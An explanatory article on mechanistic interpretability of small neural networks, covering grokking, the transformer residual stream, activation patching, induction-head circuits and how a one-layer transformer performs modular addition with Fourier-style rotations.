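# Reverse-engineering small neural networks: how information flows and why performance jumps

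## Small networks, transformers and sudden jumps

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Engineers write the training procedure but not the finished function, and it is rarely clear from the weights alone how a network gets from its input to its answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the algorithm that its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input) carry out. Some of the most complete explanations so far are of very small networks trained on tasks such as adding two numbers on a clock face or continuing a repeated sequence.

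Researchers study these networks to learn how information moves through them from input to answer, and why their performance can stay flat for a long stretch and then rise abruptly.

### A network with one hidden layer

In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that performs modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 66 and must return the remainder when their sum is divided by 67, so 40 and 30 give 3. It has one hidden layer between input and output, made up of 24 neurons, each of which holds one computed number.

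One table holds a list of 24 weights for each of the 67 possible inputs. The network adds the lists for 40 and 30 entry by entry, then replaces every negative entry with zero. This step is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and without it the calculation would reduce to a weighted sum. The resulting 24 entries are the neuron values. A second table holds 24 weights for each of the 67 possible answers. To get an answer's score, or logit, the network multiplies each neuron value by the matching weight and adds up the products. It predicts the answer with the highest logit. Together the two tables contain 3,216 weights.

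Training starts from random weights and needs a measure of error, called the loss. Pearce and colleagues used cross-entropy, a standard choice. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 67 answers has a loss of about 4.2, and one that gives the correct answer a probability of one has a loss of zero. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this thousands of times.

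The researchers randomly divide the 4,489 possible pairs of inputs into a training set and a test set (sometimes called the validation set). They use the training set to adjust the weights, and the test set only to measure how the network does on pairs it has never trained on. A network that scores well on both sets has generalised. If it scores well on the training set but badly on the test set, it has overfitted, meaning that it has in effect memorised its examples.

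Many of these experiments add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinking. Pearce and colleagues show the effect on an even simpler task, in which a network reads thirty 1s and 0s and reports whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. The network trained on a fixed set of 1,200 strings and first memorised them, with large weights spread over all thirty digits. Weight decay gradually shrank the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits, and test accuracy rose sharply when the last of those weights disappeared.

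### One token through a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its input has three tokens, such as "5", "9" and "=". The model produces its answer at the position of the equals sign, so that is the position to follow through the network.

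An embedding table converts "=" into a list of 128 numbers, and the network adds to it a second list of 128 numbers that encodes the token's position in the sequence. This running vector is the residual stream at that position. At the start it holds no information about 5 or 9.

Attention brings that information in through the layer's four heads. Each head computes how much weight to give every position up to and including the current one. It then takes a weighted average of what it reads from those positions, using only 32 numbers for each, and adds the result to the residual stream at "=". The stream there can then contain information about both inputs.

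The next component is the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, a hidden layer much like the one in the 24-neuron network. Its 512 neurons take the 128 numbers in the stream as input, apply ReLU, and add their output back to the stream. An MLP works on each position separately, so it can transform the information attention has gathered but cannot bring in more from other positions. Finally, the unembedding, another table of weights, turns the stream into 113 logits. In a trained network, the logit for 14 should be the highest.

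Leaving out some technical details, the whole path is a sum:

final stream = embedding + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a researcher can split the final vector into the contributions of individual parts. This is a large part of why transformers can be analyzed. Bigger models repeat the pair of attention and MLP many times (GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers). Most also rescale the stream before each block, a step that Nanda and colleagues left out.

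Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It can predict the next token from the current token alone, so at best it learns facts like "Obama" often following "Barack". On the addition task, the current token would always be "=", so the network would give the same answer to every sum. A transformer needs attention to use earlier tokens, as induction heads do when they continue repeated sequences.

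### Reverse-engineering, ablation and patching

Elhage and colleagues compare their aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. For a network, this means describing the algorithm and the circuit that runs it, where a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Testing inputs and outputs is not enough to identify the algorithm, since two different algorithms can give the same answers. Reading the weights can suggest an algorithm, but a striking pattern in the weights might play no part in the behaviour, so researchers also intervene on the network to check whether it does.

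Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network to see whether its behaviour depends on that part. The simplest version sets the part's activations to zero. Another replaces them with their average over many inputs, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Nanda and colleagues used ablation on the addition network, which represents numbers by sine and cosine waves at a handful of key frequencies. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

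Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces activations with others from a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, gives an example with three runs of a language model. In the first, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model answers "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. In the second, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the model answers "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation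 would locate where the model stores the language of the sentence, but not where it stores the landmark.

The direction of the swap also matters, because copying activations from a working run into a broken one tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying them the other way tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component that needs two inputs at once. Restoring either input alone has no effect, but damaging either one breaks the result. If one input is enough, restoring either one restores the result, and damaging only one has no effect. Real transformers have such redundancy in backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables another head.

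Patching one site at a time therefore misses some interactions between sites. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this for an idealised case in which the connections between sites are weighted sums plus a constant. In that case, single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions in a class of cubic interactions when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. The circuits that researchers find are also usually incomplete. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

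### The discovery of grokking

In January 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Grokking* a kind of jump that has since become a standard test case. They trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of mathematical operations: addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, compositions of permutations, and several polynomials. The network received each number as an abstract symbol, with nothing to indicate that 13 comes after 12. It trained on part of the table and had to fill in the rest.

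Power and colleagues' best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the equations in the training set. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. The network showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Anyone who had stopped at 10,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

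They gave that run an extended training budget and no weight decay to make the delay as plain as possible. In other runs, long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise, and the two accuracy curves stayed closer together with more data. On compositions of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table available, each percentage point less of training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. The network failed to generalise on one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, even with 95% of the table.

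Grokking is a sharp rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples. The term has no strict cutoff. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that researchers tend to regard a case as more grokking-like when the delay is longer, the training accuracy is closer to perfect and the rise is steeper. They also consider grokking an edge case, confined mostly to small algorithmic datasets and of little practical concern to people who train large models. They seem right about where it occurs. But grokking gives researchers a jump they can produce on demand. The addition transformers of Nanda and colleagues, trained on 30% of all pairs, grokked consistently, with test accuracy climbing to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

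### Jumps in the loss and jumps between model sizes

Two other phenomena look similar on a graph, and it is easy to run them together with grokking.

One kind of sudden jump is a plateau in the training loss followed by a rapid drop. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, produced this with a one-layer, one-head transformer that reads sixteen numbers and must output the first number followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. For example, if the input begins 5, 14, 3, the output begins 5, 2, 0. Because every training step used 256 freshly generated sequences, the network had no fixed set of examples to memorise, and training loss and test loss were practically the same throughout. In grokking, the network has already mastered its training examples when the jump comes, but during this plateau it typically got the first output right, which only requires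 copying, and failed on the sums.

The other kind of jump appears when researchers compare finished models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, scores stayed close to zero for versions of GPT-3 spanning several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose well above chance at 13 billion parameters (weights). Each score comes from a separate finished model, so the comparison doesn't show when during training the ability appeared. Researchers disagree about how much of the abruptness comes from the way the answers are scored.

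Jumps during training and jumps between sizes can nevertheless share a cause. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting weights. In individual runs, the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, and in some runs of the smaller models it never appeared. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten runs succeeded. Tests of only the finished models would have shown that the ability depends on size, but not that part of the effect of size was on when the models learned it.

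### Why the networks are small

Small tasks allow exhaustive checking. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, so Nanda and colleagues could measure test accuracy on every pair outside the training set. Researchers also know the right answer in advance, and much about what an ideal solution would look like, so they can measure how far a half-trained network has progressed towards it. Because the data contains no natural language, there are fewer competing explanations for their results.

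The networks also take little compute to train. Power and colleagues could reproduce their experiments quickly on a single graphics processor, and Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the task with thirty digits, nine for each combination of settings. Pearce and colleagues compare such models to the fruit flies used in neuroscience, whose brains are small enough for a researcher to map every connection. Elhage and colleagues chose transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, hoping that the patterns they found would also appear in larger models.

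Being able to read every weight does not guarantee understanding, though. *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC requires a full explanation to yield an accurate estimate of the network's performance by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. The largest network that ARC considers more or less fully understood by that standard has 32 weights. The next one that ARC made a serious effort to explain has 432 weights and picks the right position 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what several of its sixteen neurons compute, but most of the others are more densely connected, and the network as a whole remains unexplained.

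## How attention moves information between tokens

Attention heads are easier to interpret than neurons. A neuron applies a function like ReLU to a mixture of inputs, after which nobody can cleanly separate each input's contribution. A head with its attention weights held fixed only multiplies and adds, so a researcher can trace how much each earlier token contributed to each logit. Elhage and colleagues relied on this to study their small transformers without MLPs, which they trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. A typical one had twelve heads per layer, 768 numbers in the residual stream at each position and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

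### Heads as separate additions

To run an attention layer, programs usually join the results of all the heads end to end and multiply this long vector by one large output matrix (a table of weights that turns one vector into another). Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding up the products gives the same answer. The twelve heads therefore work independently, and each adds its own term to the residual stream.

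Four matrices define a head. At each position, W_Q turns the stream into a vector of 64 numbers called the query, and W_K turns it into another called the key. To score how much position i should draw on an earlier position j, the head multiplies the query at i by the key at j, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. W_V compresses the stream at each position j into the 64 numbers that the head will move. The head averages these vectors across positions using the attention weights, and W_O expands the result to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at i.

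W_Q and W_K only ever act as a pair, and so do W_V and W_O. Two products therefore describe the whole head:

W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

W_OV = W_O W_V

The T marks a matrix with its rows and columns swapped. W_QK determines which tokens the head attends to, and W_OV determines what it copies from them and how that changes the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats the two products the same way, as units that read from the stream and, for W_OV, write to it. Running a model with these products would be very inefficient, so they are used to analyze it.

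Multiplying matrices also shows how components in different layers connect. Suppose a head in layer 1 writes to the stream with a matrix W_O and a component in layer 2 reads from it with a matrix W_I. Other components add their own terms to the stream but don't alter the head's. The product W_I W_O therefore gives the strength of the direct connection, and the same method works however many layers separate the two components. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. If the product is close to zero, the later component picks up almost nothing from the head. This can easily happen because each head uses only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate parts without interfering. What a head writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative, and there are hints that some heads and neurons do this.

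### From tokens to logits, path by path

Write t_i for the token at position i, as a vector with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. With W_E for the embedding and W_U for the unembedding, the transformer with no layers comes down to one product:

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i

The product W_U W_E is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. It holds bigram statistics, which are facts about word pairs, such as "Obama" following "Barack".

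With one attention layer, the stream at i is the embedding plus the output of every head. Multiplying this out gives a sum:

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + sum over heads h and positions j of A_ij (W_U W_OV W_E) t_j

A_ij is the attention weight that head h gives to position j from position i, and each head has its own A and its own W_OV. Each term now corresponds to one route from an input token to the logits. The direct path skips the attention layer and is the same bigram table as before. Each of the other routes runs from an earlier token through one head to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting "path expansion". It replaces a product of layers with separate terms that a researcher can study one at a time, without changing what the model computes.

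Each head contributes two tables. The QK circuit, W_E^T W_QK W_E, gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens, leaving aside position and a constant scaling factor. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the change in each possible next token's logit if the head attends fully to a given earlier token. The rows and columns of both tables are tokens, so every entry has a readable label. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses the same division into QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path to prove bounds on the accuracy of one-layer models.

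Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two circuits separately, even though the model always uses them together. In it, someone runs the model twice. On the first run, they record every attention weight, which depends only on the QK circuits. On the second, they force the model to use the recorded weights, which makes the logits a weighted sum over the input tokens.

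### Skip-trigrams and their errors

A head in a one-layer model links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram, because any number of other tokens can stand between the earlier token and the current one. In one of their examples, "Israel" followed later by "K" raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", the Israeli parliament.

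Most of the skip-trigrams were forms of copying, in which attending to a token makes that token more likely to come next. Some make up for the way text is split into tokens. For example, " Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

Since the two circuits are separate tables, a head cannot represent every combination of three tokens. Suppose it has learned that "keep … in" often continues with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit then makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. But the OV circuit has no access to the current token, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors. Other heads or the bigram table can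 partly compensate. *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* points out that using a separate head for each skip-trigram with the same earlier token solves the problem only if there are enough heads. Otherwise, the model may spread the skip-trigrams across several heads at once.

Skip-trigrams can't explain everything a one-layer model does. *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams* gives an example with only four possible strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The last letter depends on the first two jointly. Knowing just one of them leaves T and F equally likely, so no set of skip-trigrams added together can predict it. A single layer with two heads can, because attention weights must sum to one, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. When the string starts with B, one head attends almost entirely to B and writes nothing. When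 the string starts with A, the same head attends to C or D instead and writes the correct answer. The other head handles the strings that start with B.

One of the framework's authors replied that skip-trigrams do compete for attention, but admitted not having realised that the competition could produce this behaviour. The objection seems mathematically right to me. The path expansion formula is still exact, but the entries in the tables can't be treated as a list of independent rules, because the effect of one entry can depend on which other tokens are present. The tables are also enormous, with about 2.5 billion entries for each OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a large database, because they know how it works but it contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

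### Composition of heads

A second attention layer reads a stream to which the heads of layer 1 have already added their output. A head in layer 2 can pick up that output in three ways, depending on which of its matrices reads it:

- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output feeds the query, so information gathered from elsewhere affects what the current position matches.
- In K-composition, it feeds the key, so a position can attract attention because of something other than its own token.
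- In V-composition, it feeds the value, so the later head passes on what the earlier head had already moved.

Elhage and colleagues measure composition from the weights alone. For K-composition, they multiply the later head's W_QK by the earlier head's W_OV and compute the product's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). They divide this by the norms of the two matrices and subtract the value expected for random matrices. A high result means the later head's key reads from the part of the stream that the earlier head writes to. For V-composition, they do the same with the two heads' W_OV matrices.

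Q- and K-composition change where a head attends, while V-composition in effect creates a new head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two original heads' patterns, and its W_OV is the product of their W_OV matrices. For example, if two heads each attend to the previous token, together they move information from two tokens back.

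In a model with two layers of twelve heads each, path expansion gives one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a virtual head. When the researchers ran the model repeatedly with its attention patterns frozen and removed all the virtual-head paths at once, the loss changed little. In the model they examined most closely, the important composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. Their original diagram showed almost no other composition, partly because of a software bug. In the corrected diagram, two of the second-layer heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

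### The induction circuit

This model uses K-composition to continue repeated sequences. For example, if the text after a special start token is A B C A and the sequence is repeating, the next token should be B. Two heads are enough to predict it.

The head in layer 1 is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token one step back and copies it into a separate part of the stream. The stream at position 2 then holds both its own token, B, and the fact that A came before it.

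| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Match with a query for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | preceded by start | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |

The head in layer 2 is the induction head. At position 4, it forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the matching key is at B in position 2, not at the earlier A in position 1. The head attends to position 2, reads B from the stream there and raises B's logit.

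The same account follows from the path expansion of the attention score. The term that matters for attention from position i to position j is

t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E) t_{j−1}

where W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. It compares the current token with the token before position j. If the matrix in brackets gives high scores to identical tokens, the head looks for places where the current token has just occurred. When there are none, it attends to the start token and moves almost nothing.

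The induction head works whatever tokens A and B are, because it uses what followed the token earlier in the same text. Elhage and colleagues found that it still worked on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. A copying head in a one-layer model has to rely instead on learned statistics about which tokens plausibly follow which.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough for this basic mechanism. The first layer can rely on relative position alone, and the second can rely on token comparisons alone. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can also represent induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

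Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe evidence of another induction-head mechanism in the language model GPT-2, which adds position information to its residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies that occurrence's position to the current token. The induction head then uses Q-composition to shift the copied position forward by one and attends to the token there.

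### How well the circuit describes trained models

In trained two-layer models, the heads in layer 1 seem to matter mainly for what they supply to layer 2. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this by removing the layer 1 heads' direct effect on the output while leaving the inputs to layer 2 unchanged. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

In a comment published with the study by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one. Ablating a head increases the loss, and Scherlis measured how much of that increase the idealised pattern avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the start token, avoided about 65%. Including matches of two tokens in a row added another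 10 percentage points.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, also from Redwood Research, applied a harsher test to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, using text that ended in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on this text was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received input from an unrelated text. Restoring only the information that matters under the simple two-head account recovered 35% of the gap. When the researchers restricted one input at a time, they recovered 90% for the value, 79% for the key and 51% for the query. The account was therefore weakest for the query, which under this account comes from the current token's embedding alone.

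Much of the rest came from other heads in layer 1. Some of them attend to the current token or earlier copies of it, which predictably changes how the stream represents that token. The induction heads had evidently learned to use the changed version. Accounting for this and letting queries and keys use the last three positions brought the figure to 86%. The two-head circuit therefore describes the main route correctly, but it is a poor quantitative account of even a very small trained model.

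### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key at position 2 can depend only on the token B and its position. It is the same whether A or C came before, so the head at position 4 cannot use the fact that this B followed an A. To test whether keys needed information about the previous token, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at every position with the key from the position before, in a proportion learned during training. These one-layer models got markedly better at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer models had not done.

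This leaves open whether a very wide layer could solve the task in some less direct way. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a lower bound on the size such a layer would need. For a one-layer transformer to solve the task on sequences of length n, h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m is the width of the embedding and p is the number of bits in each stored number. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant width and p growing only with the logarithm of n.

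The proof uses a two-player game. Alice has a string of k bits. Bob knows one position in the string and must name the bit there after a single message from Alice. Alice doesn't know Bob's position, so her message must contain at least k bits. Both inputs can be written as one sequence of 2k + 1 tokens. Each of Alice's bits follows a marker, which is "?" at Bob's position and 0 everywhere else, and the sequence ends with another "?". A transformer that solves the induction task will output the bit that followed the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob needs.

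At the last position, each head in a single layer computes a weighted average over all the tokens. Alice can compute the k bits' share of this average without knowing Bob's place, and send it as m numbers plus one more for the bits' total weight. Bob adds the markers' share and finishes the calculation. The message for all the heads takes a number of bits proportional to h × m × p. If that were much smaller than k, Alice and Bob could win with fewer than k bits, which is impossible.

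The theorem is about how size must grow with context length, so it explains only a limited amount about actual models. Twelve heads that each move 64 numbers at 16 bits can carry 12,288 bits, while the game requires only about 1,000 for a context of 2,048 tokens, the length that Elhage and colleagues used. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at that length, only a one-layer network of fixed size and precision that works at every length. For models of ordinary width, the better explanation is that a single layer has no simple way to build the right key, which is consistent with training results. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which two-layer transformers could learn the task and one-layer ones struggled. *Attention with Markov* reports the same difference on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it.

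A single layer also cannot recognise correctly nested brackets unless its size grows with the length of the input. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that the arguments for this are similar to those for induction.

### Tests for copying and induction

In the induction circuit, the attention score must be high when two tokens are the same, and the output must raise the logit of the attended token. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to look for both properties in the weights. If multiplying a vector v by a matrix M only scales v by a number λ, so that Mv = λv, then v is an eigenvector of M and λ is its eigenvalue. In an OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large majority of positive ones is a sign of copying. By this test, 10 of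 the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying heads.

The test shows copying on average, not for every token, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of some token when the head attends to it. Copying alone also doesn't identify an induction head, since one-layer models contain many copying heads. In the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues therefore applied the same test to the matrix that compares the current token with the preceding one. All the induction heads scored close to the maximum on both tests. They had selected these heads for strong K-composition, but that didn't guarantee the result, since strong composition could also have come with negative eigenvalues.

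For larger models, where such weight calculations become much harder, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. A head must show two properties on random tokens:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The test repeats a sequence of 25 random tokens four times after a start token, and the score is the average attention that the head gives to the right places.
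- Copying: the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. The test passes the head's output directly through the unembedding and measures how much of the total increase in logits goes to that token.

The random tokens matter because they give no help to a head that relies only on which words tend to occur together. In small attention-only models, the behavioural scores agreed well with the eigenvalues, but the two measure different things. The position-shifting heads in GPT-2 could pass the behavioural test, while a weight test that checks only for K-composition with a previous-token head would miss them. A high behavioural score therefore shows what a head does on repeated text, but not how it does it or whether it does anything else.

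### Layer normalisation, depth and MLPs

The equations above leave out layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues used in their models to rescale the stream before each block. Most of the operation can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights, except the division of the stream by a measure of its spread, which differs between inputs. Paths through different layers are therefore rescaled differently, which makes their importance hard to compare.

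A more basic problem is that the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the heads or bypasses them all, so a layer with twelve heads gives thirteen options. Two such layers have 169 paths, and 96 would have about 10^107, too many to inspect one by one. Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter more in large models than in their two-layer one, so ignoring the longer paths in large models may not be safe.

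MLPs are the largest omission, since they hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. Path expansion still works up to the input of a neuron, where it shows how strongly each token raises or lowers that input, either directly or through an attention head. It also works from the neurons of the last MLP to the logits. In between, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs, so its output can't be split into separate paths. Researchers have to work out what the neurons themselves compute, and Elhage and colleagues had little success with that in language models.

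## How a one-layer transformer does modular addition

Researchers have had more success understanding MLP neurons on modular addition. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, that adds modulo 113. After 40,000 passes through the training set, its loss on pairs held out of training was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.9999998 for the correct answer.

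Nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4, so the network had to learn how to represent numbers. It places them on circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Nanda and colleagues call this algorithm Fourier multiplication, after the Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of numbers into sine and cosine waves.

### Addition as rotation

Suppose the numbers 0 to 112 are equally spaced around a circle. Adding b to a then means starting at a and rotating by the angle from 0 to b. If the sum is 113 or more, the rotation wraps around and ends at the remainder, so the modulo operation needs no separate step.

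The network can also use circles on which neighbouring numbers are further apart. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next is an angle of

w_k = 2πk/113

where 2π is a full turn. Counting from 0 to 113 then takes k trips around the circle. Only frequencies 1 to 56 matter, because frequency 113 − k is the same circle run backwards.

A point at angle θ has the coordinates cos θ and sin θ. For each frequency it uses, the network goes through these steps:

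1. The embedding turns a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and does the same for b. This only requires a table with the right entries.
2. Attention and the MLP combine the coordinates of a and b into those of a + b, using the angle-addition identities. If x is the angle of a and y is the angle of b, the new cosine is cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the new sine is sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c).
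4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the frequencies in use.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

Step 2 is the difficult one because it multiplies factors that both depend on the input, which a weighted sum cannot do. Step 3 also contains products, but c is fixed for each logit, so cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants that the network can store as weights.

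### 5 + 4 modulo 7

With modulus 7 there are only three frequencies. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 sits at 205.7 degrees with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, which is the number 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. Step 3 then compares this point with each possible answer, and step 4 adds up the frequencies, here with equal weights:

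| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer, 2, beats the runners-up, 1 and 3, by only 0.38, because they are next to it on the circle. Adding frequency 2, where they are further away, raises the lead to 1.60. With all three frequencies, the six wrong answers tie, and the correct answer leads them by 3.5.

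Modulo 113, any single frequency scores the correct answer only about 0.0015 above the closest wrong answer, because some wrong answer is always one small step away on the circle. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two frequencies eliminates it. An answer that is off by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies but has a negative score at frequency 52. If the five frequencies that the trained network relies on had equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6.

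The network could also increase a small lead by making its weights larger, but weight decay penalises that. Pearce and colleagues say this is why their 24-neuron network uses several frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the same scoring by summed cosines in a transformer that learned modular multiplication.

### Periodic weights and activations

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence that the network works this way, and the first is its periodicity. A constant and 56 pairs of sine and cosine waves, each pair with its own frequency, can reproduce any list of 113 numbers. A table of random numbers would spread over all 56 frequencies, but only six had more than a negligible size in the network's embedding table. Only five of those six mattered much in later parts of the network, and these key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

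The attention heads and neurons were periodic too. For example, the first head's attention repeated at frequency 35 and the first neuron's activation at frequency 42. The logits, as functions of both a and b, could have contained any of 12,769 products of waves, but only 20 had a significant size, four for each key frequency.

This is suggestive, but a network could have periodic weights without carrying out the angle-addition identities.

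### Reading the answer off the neurons

The second line of evidence comes from how the neurons affect the logits. The stream also carries the attention output around the MLP directly to the unembedding, but removing this route left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss to only 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. The logits are therefore roughly the neuron activations multiplied by a single matrix, W_L = W_U W_out, where W_out writes the neurons' output to the stream.

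W_L has 113 rows and 512 columns, so its rank, the number of independent weighted sums of neurons that its output depends on, could be as high as 113. In the trained network, the rank was approximately 10, with one cosine and one sine component for each key frequency. When Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from these ten components alone, the difference from the original had a Frobenius norm below 0.55% of the original's.

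If the algorithm is right, each of the ten weighted sums should be a multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)) or sin(w_k(a+b)). The two largest terms in the sum for the cosine at frequency 14 were

44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b)

The identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, which is nearly what the network learned. A multiple of cos(w₁₄(a+b)) explained 93.2% of the variance in this sum. Across all ten sums, the figure ranged from 93.2% to 98.2%.

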